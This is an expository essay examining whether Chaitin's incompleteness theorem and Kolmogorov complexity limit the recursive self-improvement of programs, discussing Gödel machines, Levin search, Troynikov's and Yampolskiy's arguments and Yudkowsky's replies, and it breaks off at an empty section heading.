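A program that rewrites itself needs a way to decide whether to adopt a new version, and the safest way would be to prove that the new version is better. Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal theory has a fixed limit on how complex it can prove a string to be. If better programs had to be more complex, a self-improving program would soon be unable to prove that its successors were better.

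### The theorem and its proof

Let T be a formal theory, and let K(T) be the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems. Suppose that T is sound, so that everything it proves is true. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, showed that T can prove "K(x) > L" for a particular string x only if

L < K(T) + c,

where c depends on the universal machine but not on T.

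The proof uses a program that goes through the theorems of T, looks for one of the form "K(x) > L", prints that x, and halts. Suppose listing the theorems takes 5,000 bits of code, the rest of the search takes 1,000, and writing L, which is 6,022, takes 22. The whole program then has 6,022 bits. If it ever found a proof of "K(x) > 6,022", it would print x, so K(x) would be at most 6,022 and the theorem would be false. But T proves nothing false, so the search never ends, and T can't prove that any string has a complexity above 6,022.

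This is Berry's paradox with proof in place of definition. Chaitin removes even the 22 bits by having the program search for a string whose complexity provably exceeds the program's own length.

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) proves that consistency is enough for a version of the theorem in theories that contain a weak form of arithmetic. If "K(x) > L" were false, some program of at most L bits would print x, and T could prove this by following the program's run step by step. If T also proved "K(x) > L", it would be inconsistent.

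*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests 5,000 bits as a possible complexity for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that the limit on provable complexity is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and machine. If someone flips 200,000 coins, the chance that the resulting sequence has a complexity of 100,000 bits or less is below 2^−99,999. Yet if the estimate is right, neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove that the sequence's complexity exceeds 100,000 bits.

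A theory can still prove the counting argument behind that probability. So a program about to copy 200,000 coin flips into its successor can prove that the successor will almost certainly have a complexity of about 100,000 or more, but it can't prove that the particular successor it produces has a complexity that high.

Upper bounds on K(x) are much easier to prove than lower bounds, because one 500-bit program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most 500. To prove that K(x) is greater than 500, a theory must rule out every program of up to 500 bits, and it can't always prove that a program that runs forever will never print x.

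### What the limit does not measure

Chaitin thought his theorem measured the power of a set of axioms. In *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), he argued that nobody can derive a theorem from axioms that contain less information than the theorem does. On this view, a program with simple axioms would be a weak reasoner, and each more capable successor would need more complex axioms.

Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, rejects this interpretation, as Michiel van Lambalgen did in 1989. Van Lambalgen pointed out that infinitely many theories of different strength, all stronger than ordinary arithmetic, share the same limit. Raatikainen adds that complex axioms can be very weak. For example, a long list of equations of the form n = n, with huge patternless numbers for n, is extremely complex, but all of them follow from the short axiom that everything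 equals itself.

The limit also depends on how the universal machine numbers its programs. Raatikainen measures complexity by a program's number instead of its length. For any given theory, he constructs a numbering in which the limit is zero, so neither that theory nor any weaker sound one can prove that anything has a complexity above zero. In another numbering, program 1 lists the axioms, a vast block of programs that obviously do nothing follows, and the first program after the block prints the number 1. The theory can then prove that the number 1 has an enormous complexity, although the axioms have a complexity of one. This doesn't contradict Chaitin's theorem, because c depends on the machine and is also enormous here.

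Raatikainen admits that these numberings are bizarre, but he has another example that works with ordinary ones. It starts with a very weak theory of arithmetic and adds a finite list of true statements that particular programs never halt. With the right list, the new theory still proves hardly any mathematics, but its limit is higher than that of second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics.

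He traces the limit to the first program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it. This is not quite exact, because a theory might prove that a program never prints x without proving that it never halts. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the theory and print 1 if it finds one. The theory can prove that this program never prints 7 even though it can't prove that the search never ends.

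*Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* defends part of Chaitin's idea with a different measure. Arithmetic trivially proves every statement of the form "n + 1 = 1 + n", and these statements can be as complex as the number n. But if we subtract a statement's length from its complexity, a theory's theorems can't be significantly more complex than the theory itself. The subtraction removes the complexity that comes from writing down a long number.

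So the limit doesn't determine how good a program is at mathematics. It matters to a self-improving program only if the program needs to prove that something is complex.

### The argument about successors

We need two more premises to turn the theorem into a limit on self-improvement. The first is that a better successor has a higher Kolmogorov complexity than its parent, and the second is that a program adopts a successor only after proving that it is better. A program p would then have to prove "K(q) > K(p)" before adopting q.

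Suppose every program in a chain reasons in the same theory T, and T proves each one more complex than the last. Complexity is a whole number, so each step adds at least one bit. By adding up the steps, T could prove that the 10,000th program has a complexity of at least 9,999. If the limit is 6,022, this is impossible, so the chain must end after about 6,000 steps. Starting with a seed of ten million bits doesn't help, because T can't prove that the seed is anywhere near that complex.

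For a closed program, Chaitin's theorem adds little to the output bound, which already prevents a successor from being much more complex than its parent. The theorem matters more for programs that receive outside data. A program that copies a billion bits of weather records into its successor probably makes the successor far more complex, but it can't prove that it has done so.

The program also has no reason to try. If the records are meant to improve the forecasts, it needs evidence about the forecasts. So we should ask whether the same difficulty arises when the program tries to prove something about ability.

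### Powerful predictors that no theory can identify

A limit on what can be proved does arise for one kind of ability, predicting sequences. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. Legg proves that for each formal theory there is a number m such that, when n is greater than m, the theory can't prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, although infinitely many predictors do. He estimates that m is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and machine.

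The proof follows Chaitin's. A program searches the theory's theorems for a statement of this form, with a fixed n, and prints the predictor it mentions. This program contains the theory, the number n and some fixed code, so its length grows only with the logarithm of n. But by Legg's earlier theorem, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n. For large n, the program would be shorter than the complexity of the predictor it prints, which is a contradiction.

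Legg states this for consistent theories, but the proof also needs the theory's claims about predictors to be true. Chaitin's theorem does not need this assumption, because any false claim that a string is complex could be disproved by running a short program that outputs the string. A false claim that a predictor learns infinitely many sequences may never be disproved this way.

A theory can still narrow down the candidates. Legg's construction is complete except for h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. Because h is between 0 and 2^(n+1) − 1, the theory can list 2^(n+1) programs and prove that at least one of them is a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. For large n, it can't prove which one.

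Legg concludes that nobody can discover extremely powerful predictors mathematically, and that work on very general ones must eventually become mainly experimental. But this doesn't apply to his short, hopelessly slow predictor for the sequences that a real computer could print at length, because he proves that it works.

A theory can also prove that one predictor is better than another without measuring the complexity of either. For any predictor p₁ that provably always gives an answer, there is a sequence in which each term is the opposite of p₁'s guess. A second predictor, p₂, counts the errors made by p₁ and by a program that prints this sequence, and follows whichever has made fewer. Then p₂ learns everything that p₁ learns, plus a sequence on which p₁ is always wrong. The same construction produces p₃ from p₂, and so on forever.

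One short proof covers every step, so a closed program can write an endless chain of successors, each of which provably learns more than its parent. By the chain bound, even the billionth is hardly more complex than the first. These successors have no practical use, because each learns only one more contrived sequence than its parent and takes longer to answer. But they are a counterexample to the claim that provable improvement must eventually stop.

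### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber designs a self-improving program that changes itself only after it proves that the change is worthwhile. The program starts with a method for its task, such as controlling a robot, and a second component that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own starting code, the rewards, and whatever people know about the environment. The program can also turn the observed contents of its memory into theorems, so outside data can enter its proofs.

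The machine searches for a rewrite of its program and a proof that making the rewrite now gives a higher expected reward than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, it carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber calls every such change "globally optimal" because leaving the program as it is means continuing the search, so the comparison already accounts for every rewrite the search might find later. However, a better program may exist that the search would take too long to find. The proof guarantees only that switching now has a higher expected reward than waiting, provided the axioms are right.

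A Gödel machine has to prove that switching to its successor has a higher expected reward than not switching, but it doesn't have to prove that the successor is more complex. Nor does it need to calculate the two expected rewards, as long as it can prove which is higher. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this is worth the brief interruption needed to make the change, whatever the exact gain.

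Many improvements in speed have straightforward proofs. Suppose a program sorts a million records by comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. Its successor repeatedly merges shorter sorted lists into longer ones, which takes about 20 million. A theory can prove that both programs always produce the same sorted list and that the second needs far fewer comparisons. The proof doesn't depend on whether the second program's text is more or less complex than the first's.

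Hutter's search for the fastest algorithm also works by proof. As Schmidhuber describes it, the search looks for programs that provably compute a given function within a provable time limit, and it spends most of its time running the one with the best limit so far. Apart from a fixed delay, it is almost as fast as the fastest program with such a proof. But the delay may be enormous, and the search can't rewrite itself to reduce it. A Gödel machine could, if it proved that the change was worthwhile.

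Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful, and that in some artificial environments it could never prove any improvement useful. Löb's theorem is a separate obstacle, because a rewritten machine will act on new proofs, and a theory generally can't prove that its own proofs are reliable.

Schmidhuber replies that these restrictions shouldn't worry anyone, because humans can't do much either when no proof exists. This seems to overlook that people adopt engines and medicines because they did well in trials, without proof that they will keep doing well. A Gödel machine could use trial results too, but only if its axioms specify how much the results should count.

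### Testing instead of proving

A program can drop the second premise and judge its successors by testing them. Chaitin's theorem does not restrict what a test can show. If a successor solves 90 of 100 problems within a minute each, the record of the run proves that it did, but it can't prove that the successor will do as well on other problems.

Schmidhuber had earlier used such a method, which he calls the success-story algorithm. The program changes itself and from time to time checks whether rewards have come in faster since each change. It undoes the changes that fail the check and builds on the others. Because the check covers rewards up to the present, a change also gets credit for later changes it made possible. Schmidhuber reports that programs using this method solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe.

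The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with test scores. It starts with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. In each round, the system takes an agent from its archive, has it rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. It keeps working versions in the archive even if they are not the best, since a mediocre agent may later produce a better one. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

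These gains came without any proof that a new agent was better, so self-improvement does not require the second premise. They don't show what a closed program could do, because the language model had learned from a huge amount of human writing and the test problems supplied more outside information. The scores may also be inaccurate, because a language model may have seen the solutions to published problems in training, and a badly written test can reject a correct repair.

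### Axioms from outside

A program that reasons by proof could also try to obtain new axioms. Coin flips are enough to get past Chaitin's limit. Suppose a program flips 200,000 coins and adopts the axiom that the result has a complexity above 100,000. This axiom is almost certainly true, and it takes the program past its old limit. As Chaitin's theorem requires, the new theory is much more complex than the old one, because it contains the 200,000 flips, but the program has learned nothing useful from them.

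A much better axiom would state how many programs of up to n bits halt. Chaitin shows that such an axiom takes only about n bits and is enough to work out the complexity of every string up to n. The program runs all the candidates until that many have halted, which proves that the others never will. It could settle many open questions this way. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true exactly if a short program that looks for a counterexample never halts.

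No program can compute this number for every n, but there might be another way to get it. *Forbidden Information* (Levin, 2013) examines this possibility for arithmetic. Gödel proved that no program can list a consistent set of axioms that settles every arithmetical statement. But many such sets exist, and a task with more than one solution may be possible even if no algorithm can do it. For instance, rolling dice easily produces long incompressible strings, which no algorithm can generate. There is even an artificial theory that no program can complete, but flipping a coin to choose one axiom from each pair on a list completes it with 99% probability.

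Gödel hoped that mathematicians could do the same for arithmetic by insight. In 1961 he wrote that new axioms keep becoming evident, in a way a machine can't imitate.

Levin's theorem shows how much information this would take. It concerns programs that print either 0 or 1 if they halt, and the question of whether each one prints 1. Arithmetic can prove the answer for every program that halts. A completion of arithmetic must also include answers for the programs that never halt, and Levin's theorem holds whichever answers those are. Levin proves that any table with an answer for every n-bit program, correct for those that halt, contains nearly n bits of information about the first digits of a halting probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program halts. These digits are enough to work out which short programs halt.

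The information can fall short of n bits by K(K(n) | n) plus a constant. If n is a million, K(K(n) | n) is at most about 10 bits plus another constant. In an earlier version of the paper, Levin gave the shortfall as only a constant.

The proof constructs a program P that tries to contradict every simple table. P goes through the n-bit questions in order. At each question, it gives every table that agrees with its answers so far a weight of 2^−k, where k is the table's complexity given n. The weights add up to at most 1. P waits until the tables that give one of the two answers have a combined weight of more than 2^−n, then gives the other answer, which eliminates those tables.

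There are 2^n questions, and each answer eliminates more than 2^−n of the weight, so P must get stuck at some question. The remaining tables then have a combined weight of at most 2 × 2^−n, so each takes at least n − 1 bits to describe. But someone who knows where P got stuck can ignore all the other tables and describe a remaining one in about n fewer bits. Every remaining table therefore shares about n bits of information with the place where P got stuck, which is a piece of halting information. A completion of arithmetic must also be correct about P, so it contains one of these tables and shares that information too.

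A program that flips coins will therefore almost never produce a correct table. The probability is about 2^−n, apart from a correction factor that grows very slowly. For 100-bit questions, 2^−n is about one in 10^30.

Whether anything else in the physical world could supply the table depends on Levin's independence postulate. Suppose a mathematical definition of d bits picks out a sequence X, and directions of k bits lead to a physical object Y. The postulate is that

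I(X : Y) < d + k + c,

where c is a small constant. If the definition takes 1,000 bits and the directions take 500, then X and Y share at most about 1,500 bits of information. A table for million-bit questions would need to share about a million bits with the halting probability, which has a short definition, so no object that is easy to locate contains one.

Levin argues from his conservation laws that unlimited halting information would have to come from some elementary process with no further explanation. He can't rule out such a process, but he compares the postulate that none exists to the principle that nobody can get power from uniform heat.

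The postulate still allows much progress on particular questions, since a program can adopt ten good axioms without completing arithmetic. Chaitin suggests that mathematicians may adopt new axioms much as physicists adopt new laws, and he notes that number theorists already use the unproven Riemann hypothesis extensively. A self-improving program could do the same, though it would risk adopting a false axiom.

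### A light in the sky

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that receives halting information from outside, through a light in the sky that flashes on or off to show whether each program halts. An AI that relied on this light could answer questions that no closed program can. But it couldn't tell that the answers were true unless it already had the mathematical ability to settle those questions itself. Its makers would have to build it to trust the light, and the light would have to happen to be right.

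The AI could check some of the answers. If the light indicates that a program halts, the AI can run the program until it does, but running a program can't confirm that it never halts.

A long record of correct answers would not show that the light is always right, although Yudkowsky thinks that people trust arithmetic partly because it has never produced a contradiction. Suppose that a machine behind the light runs every program for 10^24 steps and signals "never halts" for those still running. An observer with a slower computer would never catch a mistake, yet the light would be wrong about every program that halts later than that.

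Yudkowsky also doubts that observation can give an AI justified mathematical knowledge that it couldn't get without external input. With unlimited memory, a program without external input could list every possible sensory experience up to some length, along with its own reactions. The list would include any proof within that length that someone could show it.

Real programs don't have the time or memory to search through all possible proofs. A 10,000-bit proof is one of 2^10,000 strings of that length. Someone who shows the program the proof therefore gives it something it might never have found alone, and the program can check the proof quickly without trusting the source.

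## Whether higher Kolmogorov complexity means more capability

The output bound limits a successor's complexity. To show that it also limits the successor's capability, an argument needs the further premise that a more capable program must have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than a less capable one. Anton Troynikov tried to prove this premise in 2023, so his version is the easiest to test.

### Troynikov's argument

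Troynikov is an AI and robotics engineer whose company is called Chroma. He doesn't doubt that AI can become powerful. Troynikov, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, expects machines to match people, mainly because human intellect is "rather weak" in the grand scheme of things. He made his argument against self-improvement on Twitter, and *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes most of it. In outline:

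1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the information available.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
3. A more intelligent program expresses more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex itself.
4. To improve itself, a program must therefore write a program more complex than itself.
5. No program can do that, so self-improvement is impossible.

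Step 5 is nearly right for a closed program. The output bound allows a successor's complexity to exceed its parent's by a constant, so a gain of a few hundred bits may not be a contradiction. Step 5 is wrong for a program that takes in data. A commenter objected that the argument would also prove that a growing child can't learn. Restricting the argument to closed programs answers that objection, because children take in data.

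Step 3 is the key premise. Troynikov argues that no simpler program can predict as well as the original, because he takes the original's complexity to be the minimum for that level of intelligence. But a program's complexity is the length of the shortest program that does exactly the same thing, including making the same mistakes. A much simpler program could reach the same level of intelligence while making different mistakes.

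A short program can correctly say whether each number up to a million is prime. Another program gives the wrong answer for 100,000 of those numbers, scattered without any pattern. Any program that behaves the same way must encode which numbers those are, and that typically takes about 469,000 bits. So the program that is right 90% of the time is far more complex than the one that is always right.

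*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes this point about reasoning in general. An ideal reasoner that starts from Solomonoff's probabilities and updates them correctly has a short description. A flawed reasoner predicts worse but can be almost arbitrarily complex, because its description must specify exactly how it goes wrong in each case. No program can be that ideal reasoner, but the prime-number example doesn't depend on an impossible program.

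### Better programs that are simpler

Random bits are the simplest way to add complexity without adding skill. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky remarks that "swallowing a bucket of random bits" also raises a mind's complexity. If a program stores a million coin flips and recites them on request, both the program and the function it computes become about a million bits more complex. The program can now recite those flips, but it is no better at anything else.

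A comment on Troynikov's argument gives an example in which a program improves by becoming simpler. One program stores a hundred measurements of the path of a ball thrown on the Moon and draws straight lines between them. Another stores the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity, and computes a parabola.

Suppose each measurement is a height in millimetres, with a typical error of 10 centimetres. Describing the hundred errors takes about 870 bits, and the first program has to contain them because they affect its predictions. The parabola needs only a short formula and three numbers, which fit in about 60 bits. If the first program also has a routine for fitting curves, it can write the second one without any new data. Fitting a curve to a hundred points averages out most of the errors, so the second program predicts better than the first even though it is simpler. Its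 predictions along the path are typically off by less than 2 centimetres.

Without measurement errors, the parabola would generate all hundred measurements, and the table would be hardly more complex than the formula.

Another example in the same comment involves two objects, A and B, that are about to collide. One program stores the position of every atom in A and nothing about B. The other stores only the mass, position and velocity of each object, and it predicts the collision much better with far less data. This is a good counterexample to the premise, but it doesn't show that a closed program can improve. By Levin's law, the first program can't compute where B is, so it couldn't write the second.

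A short program can also find and run programs much longer than itself. Levin's universal search takes a problem and a fast way to check answers. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of length *l* a fraction 2^−*l* of the computing time, and stops when one prints an answer that passes the check. According to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, if a program of length *l* solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^*l* times as long as that program would need to find and check its answer. The search uses the same code for every *l*.

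This is consistent with the output bound because the problem counts as an input. The winner can be far more complex than the search alone, but not much more complex than the search and the problem combined.

The factor of 2^*l* makes this kind of search impractical for long programs. Suppose the solution takes a million steps to compute and check. On a machine that runs 10^18 steps per second, finding a 60-bit program could take two weeks, and finding a 100-bit program could take 40 billion years. Hutter notes that people have used Levin search successfully on fairly difficult machine-learning problems, but only with careful handling. The example is still a fair reply to Troynikov, because he doesn't count running time either.

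### Yudkowsky's non sequitur

Yudkowsky examined a related argument in 2008. He asked how anyone could connect Kolmogorov complexity to intelligence, when random noise is the most complex by that measure. The best candidate he found for a connection was the halting problem, the task of telling which programs eventually stop.

Suppose that a solver gives the right answer for every program of up to N bits. We can build a program that contains the solver, asks it whether this very program will halt, and then does the opposite. (The program can get hold of its own text in the same way as a quine.) The solver can't be right about this program, so the program must be longer than N bits. But it consists of the solver plus a few fixed instructions. Therefore

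N < K(solver) + O(1),

and a solver that handles every program of up to a million bits must have a complexity of about a million or more.

Yudkowsky calls it a non sequitur to conclude from the theorem that a mind can solve more problems by becoming more complex, and that it must take in outside data to do so. The theorem gives a minimum complexity for a certain ability, but it doesn't imply that a program with that much complexity has the ability.

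Two programs can have the same Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant, and still differ greatly in capability. For example, a solver for the halting problem can contain the number of programs of up to N bits that halt, as in Chaitin's axiom. It runs all the programs of up to N bits until that many have halted, then concludes that the rest never will. This solver settles every case and is close to the minimum length. Adding one to the number makes it wait forever for another program to halt, so it never gives an answer about any program that runs forever.

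Yudkowsky expected even the best case to be poor. He wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 states could settle the question for every machine with up to 50. This is too pessimistic for programs measured in bits, because the solver that contains the right number comes close to the limit. But he is right about typical programs, since hardly any contain that number.

### A civilisation from 400 bits

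One of Yudkowsky's examples is a short program with unlimited memory that simulates a universe. Life evolves there and develops science. Its descendants spread across galaxies and share what they learn for a very long time. The program then shows the inhabitants a problem and instructions for answering it.

The civilisation as a whole, with everything it has ever discovered, has a complexity of 400 bits "or however long the original program was". The person who wrote the program and any single inhabitant of the simulated universe are each far more complex, because specifying one particular brain takes much more than 400 bits. Yudkowsky asks which is more powerful, the "complex" mind or the "simple" civilisation it belongs to.

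Nobody has written such a program, and the figure of 400 bits, equivalent to about 50 characters of text, is a guess. If Kolmogorov was right that reasonable universal machines differ by hundreds of bits, the same universe might take 100 bits on one machine and 900 on another. Yudkowsky also assumes that a universe with short, computable laws can produce intelligent life without further information.

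The exact figure doesn't matter much, as long as the civilisation has a shorter description than something less capable. Mahoney estimated that a human brain can learn about a billion bits. If the program took 400 million bits, the civilisation would still be simpler than such a brain and vastly better at mathematics. The example makes it very plausible that great ability can have a short description, but it doesn't prove that any particular short program has great ability. It also doesn't show what a closed program could do on real hardware, where memory and time are limited.

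Yudkowsky accepts that a closed system has some limit. He thinks that, if the known laws of physics are right, a self-improving mind without senses couldn't get better at mathematics than one of these enormous civilisations. For instance, it couldn't find the longest that a 100-state Turing machine can run before halting. He thinks the theorems show nothing more about closed systems, and that the argument is popular because the word "complexity" makes people imagine an impressive machine with countless gears.

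### If the seed is already as short as possible

A reader commenting on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* offers a better defense of Troynikov's premise, suggesting that Troynikov was thinking of a seed that is already the shortest program at its level of performance.

With this assumption, the premise is almost true by definition. Let p be the shortest program whose error is at most 10%. A program with an error of 5% also has an error of at most 10%, so it can't be shorter than p. It must be longer, unless several programs tie for the shortest and p isn't the best of them. By the output bound, a closed p can write a program with an error of at most 5% only if the shortest such program is at most a constant longer than p.

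Researchers in statistics have studied a curve much like this one, called Kolmogorov's structure function. For a fixed set of data, it gives the closest fit a model can achieve within each limit on the model's complexity. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the function determines the best-fitting model at every level of complexity. Raising the limit can never make the best available fit worse, because all the simpler models are still available.

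Higher Kolmogorov complexity may not make the best model any better at prediction. For the measurements from the Moon, describing a parabola takes about a hundred bits. A more complex model can match the hundred measurements more closely, but only by storing their errors, which don't help predict the next throw.

A real seed is very unlikely to be the shortest program at its level of capability. People write programs that they and their colleagues can understand, with repeated code and arbitrary choices. Programs also make arbitrary mistakes, which can add hundreds of thousands of bits, as in the prime-number example. Suppose that a seed has a complexity of ten million bits, and that some program of one million bits performs equally well. The output bound then permits any successor below ten million bits, including every better program between one and ten million bits. The bound doesn't determine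 whether the seed can find one of those programs.

Nobody could confirm that a seed had reached the minimum either. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* shows that a search can approach the best-fitting model by finding shorter and shorter descriptions of the data, but it can't steadily approach the value that measures how good the fit is. By Chaitin's argument, a formal theory can't prove that a very long program is the shortest at its level.

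Even the shortest possible seed might improve itself in the ordinary sense. One commenter points out that the simplest predictor might build a series of better and better programs while working out its prediction. Its performance would then already include everything these programs contribute, so the theorem would still hold even though an engineer watching the machine would see it improve.

### What happens with a time limit

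The defence also leaves out running time, as do Troynikov's definitions. Steve Byrnes raised this in his reply to Troynikov. If we count only programs that answer within one second, the first half of the defence still works, since the shortest program with an error of at most 10% can't be longer than any program that does better. So a better program may well have to be longer.

The output bound no longer applies if the program must answer within a time limit. Its proof describes a successor as "run the parent, then run whatever it prints", which is a short description if the parent is short. But if the parent takes a month to print its successor, this description takes a month to give its first answer. The shortest program that answers within a second might be the successor's full text, which could be millions of bits long. AlphaZero, for example, has a short learning program that produces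 large trained networks.

So the argument relies on two different measures of complexity. A closed program can't make its successor much more complex if running time is ignored, but the successor may not need more complexity to be better. If running time counts, a better successor may need to be longer, but then nothing prevents the original program from writing it.

Experiments by Finzi and colleagues support the idea that computation can produce a lot of structure from a short rule. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a random row of 64 cells after 48 updates. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the researchers estimate that this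 rule produced by far the most learnable structure. Given the starting rows, the three sets of results have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program with an 8-bit rule number generates each one.

In another experiment, the researchers hid some of the starting cells from the model. The model had to guess the hidden cells, which the program that generated the data never had to do, so it had to learn a method that the program didn't contain. The model learned more structure as more cells were hidden, until the task needed too much computing power.

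Hutter's proof-based search for the fastest algorithm seems to make short programs a good choice even when speed matters. Adding the search to the shortest program that provably computes a function makes that program longer by only a constant. The combined program takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program the search could find, not counting a fixed delay and the time spent computing time limits. A longer program therefore gains little speed on large enough inputs.

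However, if the proof for the fast program is 1,000 bits long, Hutter's formula gives a delay of more than 10^302 steps. For any input that people will ever use, a longer program that contains the fast method directly would be better. The result also depends on having proofs. Hutter cites a theorem by Manuel Blum that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones.

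Some people have looked for a measure that combines program length and running time. *Computation complexity of AGI design* guesses that a program's intelligence is related to its Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. If a seed program takes 10^30 steps to write its successor, the successor's Levin complexity can exceed the seed's length by only about 100 bits, plus a constant. Each extra bit represents a doubling of the computing time, so 100 bits represents an enormous amount of work, even though the limit looks similar to the earlier one. Nobody has shown how much capability that work would add.

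### Tasks that need a minimum length

For some tasks there really is a minimum complexity, and it rises with performance. The clearest cases are tasks that require particular facts. Suppose a program has to give the birthdays of 1,000 people from their names, and there is no pattern that links the two. Asking the program about each person in turn produces the whole list, so

K(birthdays | names) ≤ K(program) + O(1).

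Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so a program that outputs them all correctly needs a complexity of at least about 8,500 bits. If it only has to get 900 of them right, the minimum is about 7,200 bits. On this task, Troynikov's premise is true of the shortest program at each score, because a higher score requires more stored information.

A closed seed of ten million bits therefore can't write a successor that stores the birthdays of two million people, since those would take about 17 million bits. Except by luck, it also can't write one that stores even 20 birthdays it has no information about, for the same reason it can't predict 20 hidden coin flips.

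The other cases are tasks that require success on everything up to some level of complexity. By Legg's theorem, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. The halting problem has a similar minimum. In these cases too, reaching the minimum isn't enough, because a program can be that complex without containing the right information.

Many useful jobs need both facts and reasoning. A program that recommends drug doses needs data on how each drug affects the body, and a closed program that lacks this data can't generate it. But if the program already has the results of every relevant trial and analyses them badly, its successor could recommend much better doses from the same results without being any more complex.

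## Whether a program that can build a better one is already as good

Suppose a program analyses drug trials badly and writes a successor that analyses the same trials well. A sceptic could say that nothing has improved, because the parent could always get the better analysis by writing the successor and running it. This objection doesn't use Kolmogorov complexity. If it is sound, then by the same reasoning no program can build anything better than itself. Mahoney stated this claim in one sentence in 2008, and Yampolskiy tried to prove it.

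### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Let R be a self-improving program and X a problem. The proof has five steps:

1. R can't solve X.
2. Suppose that R modifies its own source code and can then solve X.
3. R made the modification itself, so the modification could be part of R's method for solving X.
4. R could therefore solve X all along, which contradicts step 1.
5. So R can't make any modification that would let it solve X.

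Step 4 fails because "can't solve X" has two meanings. It might mean that R never solves X, however long it runs and however often it rewrites itself. The proof is then valid but empty, because step 1 rules out the rewrite assumed in step 2. It doesn't apply to a program that can't solve X now but would after a rewrite, which is the kind of program in dispute.

The other meaning is that R, as it stands, can't solve X within the time allowed. In that case, steps 1 and 2 can both be true. Suppose X is the task of computing the determinant of a 20-by-20 table of numbers within one second. (A determinant is a single number that shows, among other things, whether a set of equations has exactly one solution.) R expands the table row by row, which takes more than 2.4 × 10^18 multiplications, or over 77 years at a billion per second. R then experiments with its own code for a day and discovers elimination,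 which subtracts multiples of one row from another and needs only about 2,700 multiplications. The successor uses this method and finishes in about three microseconds. R couldn't do the same within the one-second limit, because it needed a day to discover elimination.

If the deadline were two days, the sceptic would be right, since R could write the successor first and still finish on time. In general, a builder can do whatever its successor can do if it has enough extra time to build the successor, which it only has to do once. For a thousand determinants, the old method takes more than 77,000 years, while the rewrite and the new method together take a day and about three milliseconds.

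In the same paper, Yampolskiy counts solving the same problems faster or with less memory as a kind of improvement, so his proof doesn't rule out everything he calls self-improvement. He also suggests that intelligence might be a resource like energy, in which case a program couldn't produce extra intelligence, just as an engineer can't build a perpetual motion machine. The determinant example doesn't fit this analogy, because one day of computing saves decades every time someone uses the result.

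Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the "already as good" argument with the example of Einstein's mother. If building something better required being as good already, she would have to have been as good a physicist as her son. This is an effective reply to the principle, but it doesn't show that a program can improve without external input. She didn't design his brain, and he learned physics from books, teachers and the results of other people's experiments.

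Yampolskiy also argues that a program may be unable to understand itself well enough to improve. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a program that simulates itself completely would use all its memory on the simulation. But a program rarely needs a complete simulation of itself to build a better one. To replace its determinant routine, R only has to understand what that routine is for and check that the new one gives the same answers.

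### What rewriting cannot add

The "already as good" argument has a rigorous core, which Lu (2026) works out in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* for programs that can rewrite every part of themselves, including the part that makes the improvements.

Let A be an outside source of answers that a program may consult, such as a database. Let C(A) be the class of all yes-or-no tasks that some program can decide using A, with no limit on time or memory. Lu proves that if a self-revising process has access only to A and eventually gives the right answer to every question in a task, the task belongs to C(A). This holds no matter how many times the process replaces its own improver.

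The proof formalises the sceptic's idea with one fixed program that simulates the whole process step by step, including each rewrite, and prints the final answer. This program decides the same task without rewriting itself. Self-revision therefore cannot let a program decide the halting problem, or the corresponding problem for programs that consult A.

The theorem covers the whole process, not just each successor, because otherwise a chain of ordinary programs could appear to do the impossible. For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. Both programs are trivial, so the difficulty is in choosing between them, and if someone outside the process chooses, that choice is an outside resource.

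C(A) ignores speed, so a program can still improve a lot by getting faster. Lu's example is a program that keeps adding answers to a table. Suppose each answer takes an hour to compute and a microsecond to look up. After a year, the program can answer 8,760 questions almost instantly, and that number keeps growing for as long as the program has time and storage, while C(A) stays the same.

C(A) is so broad that it leaves out most of what people mean by knowledge. Lu proves that adding any fixed, finite file to a program leaves C(A) unchanged, because some other program already has the file's contents written into it. A list of a million people's birthdays therefore doesn't change C(A), although it greatly helps a program that has to state those birthdays.

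### Better questions, but no fewer answers

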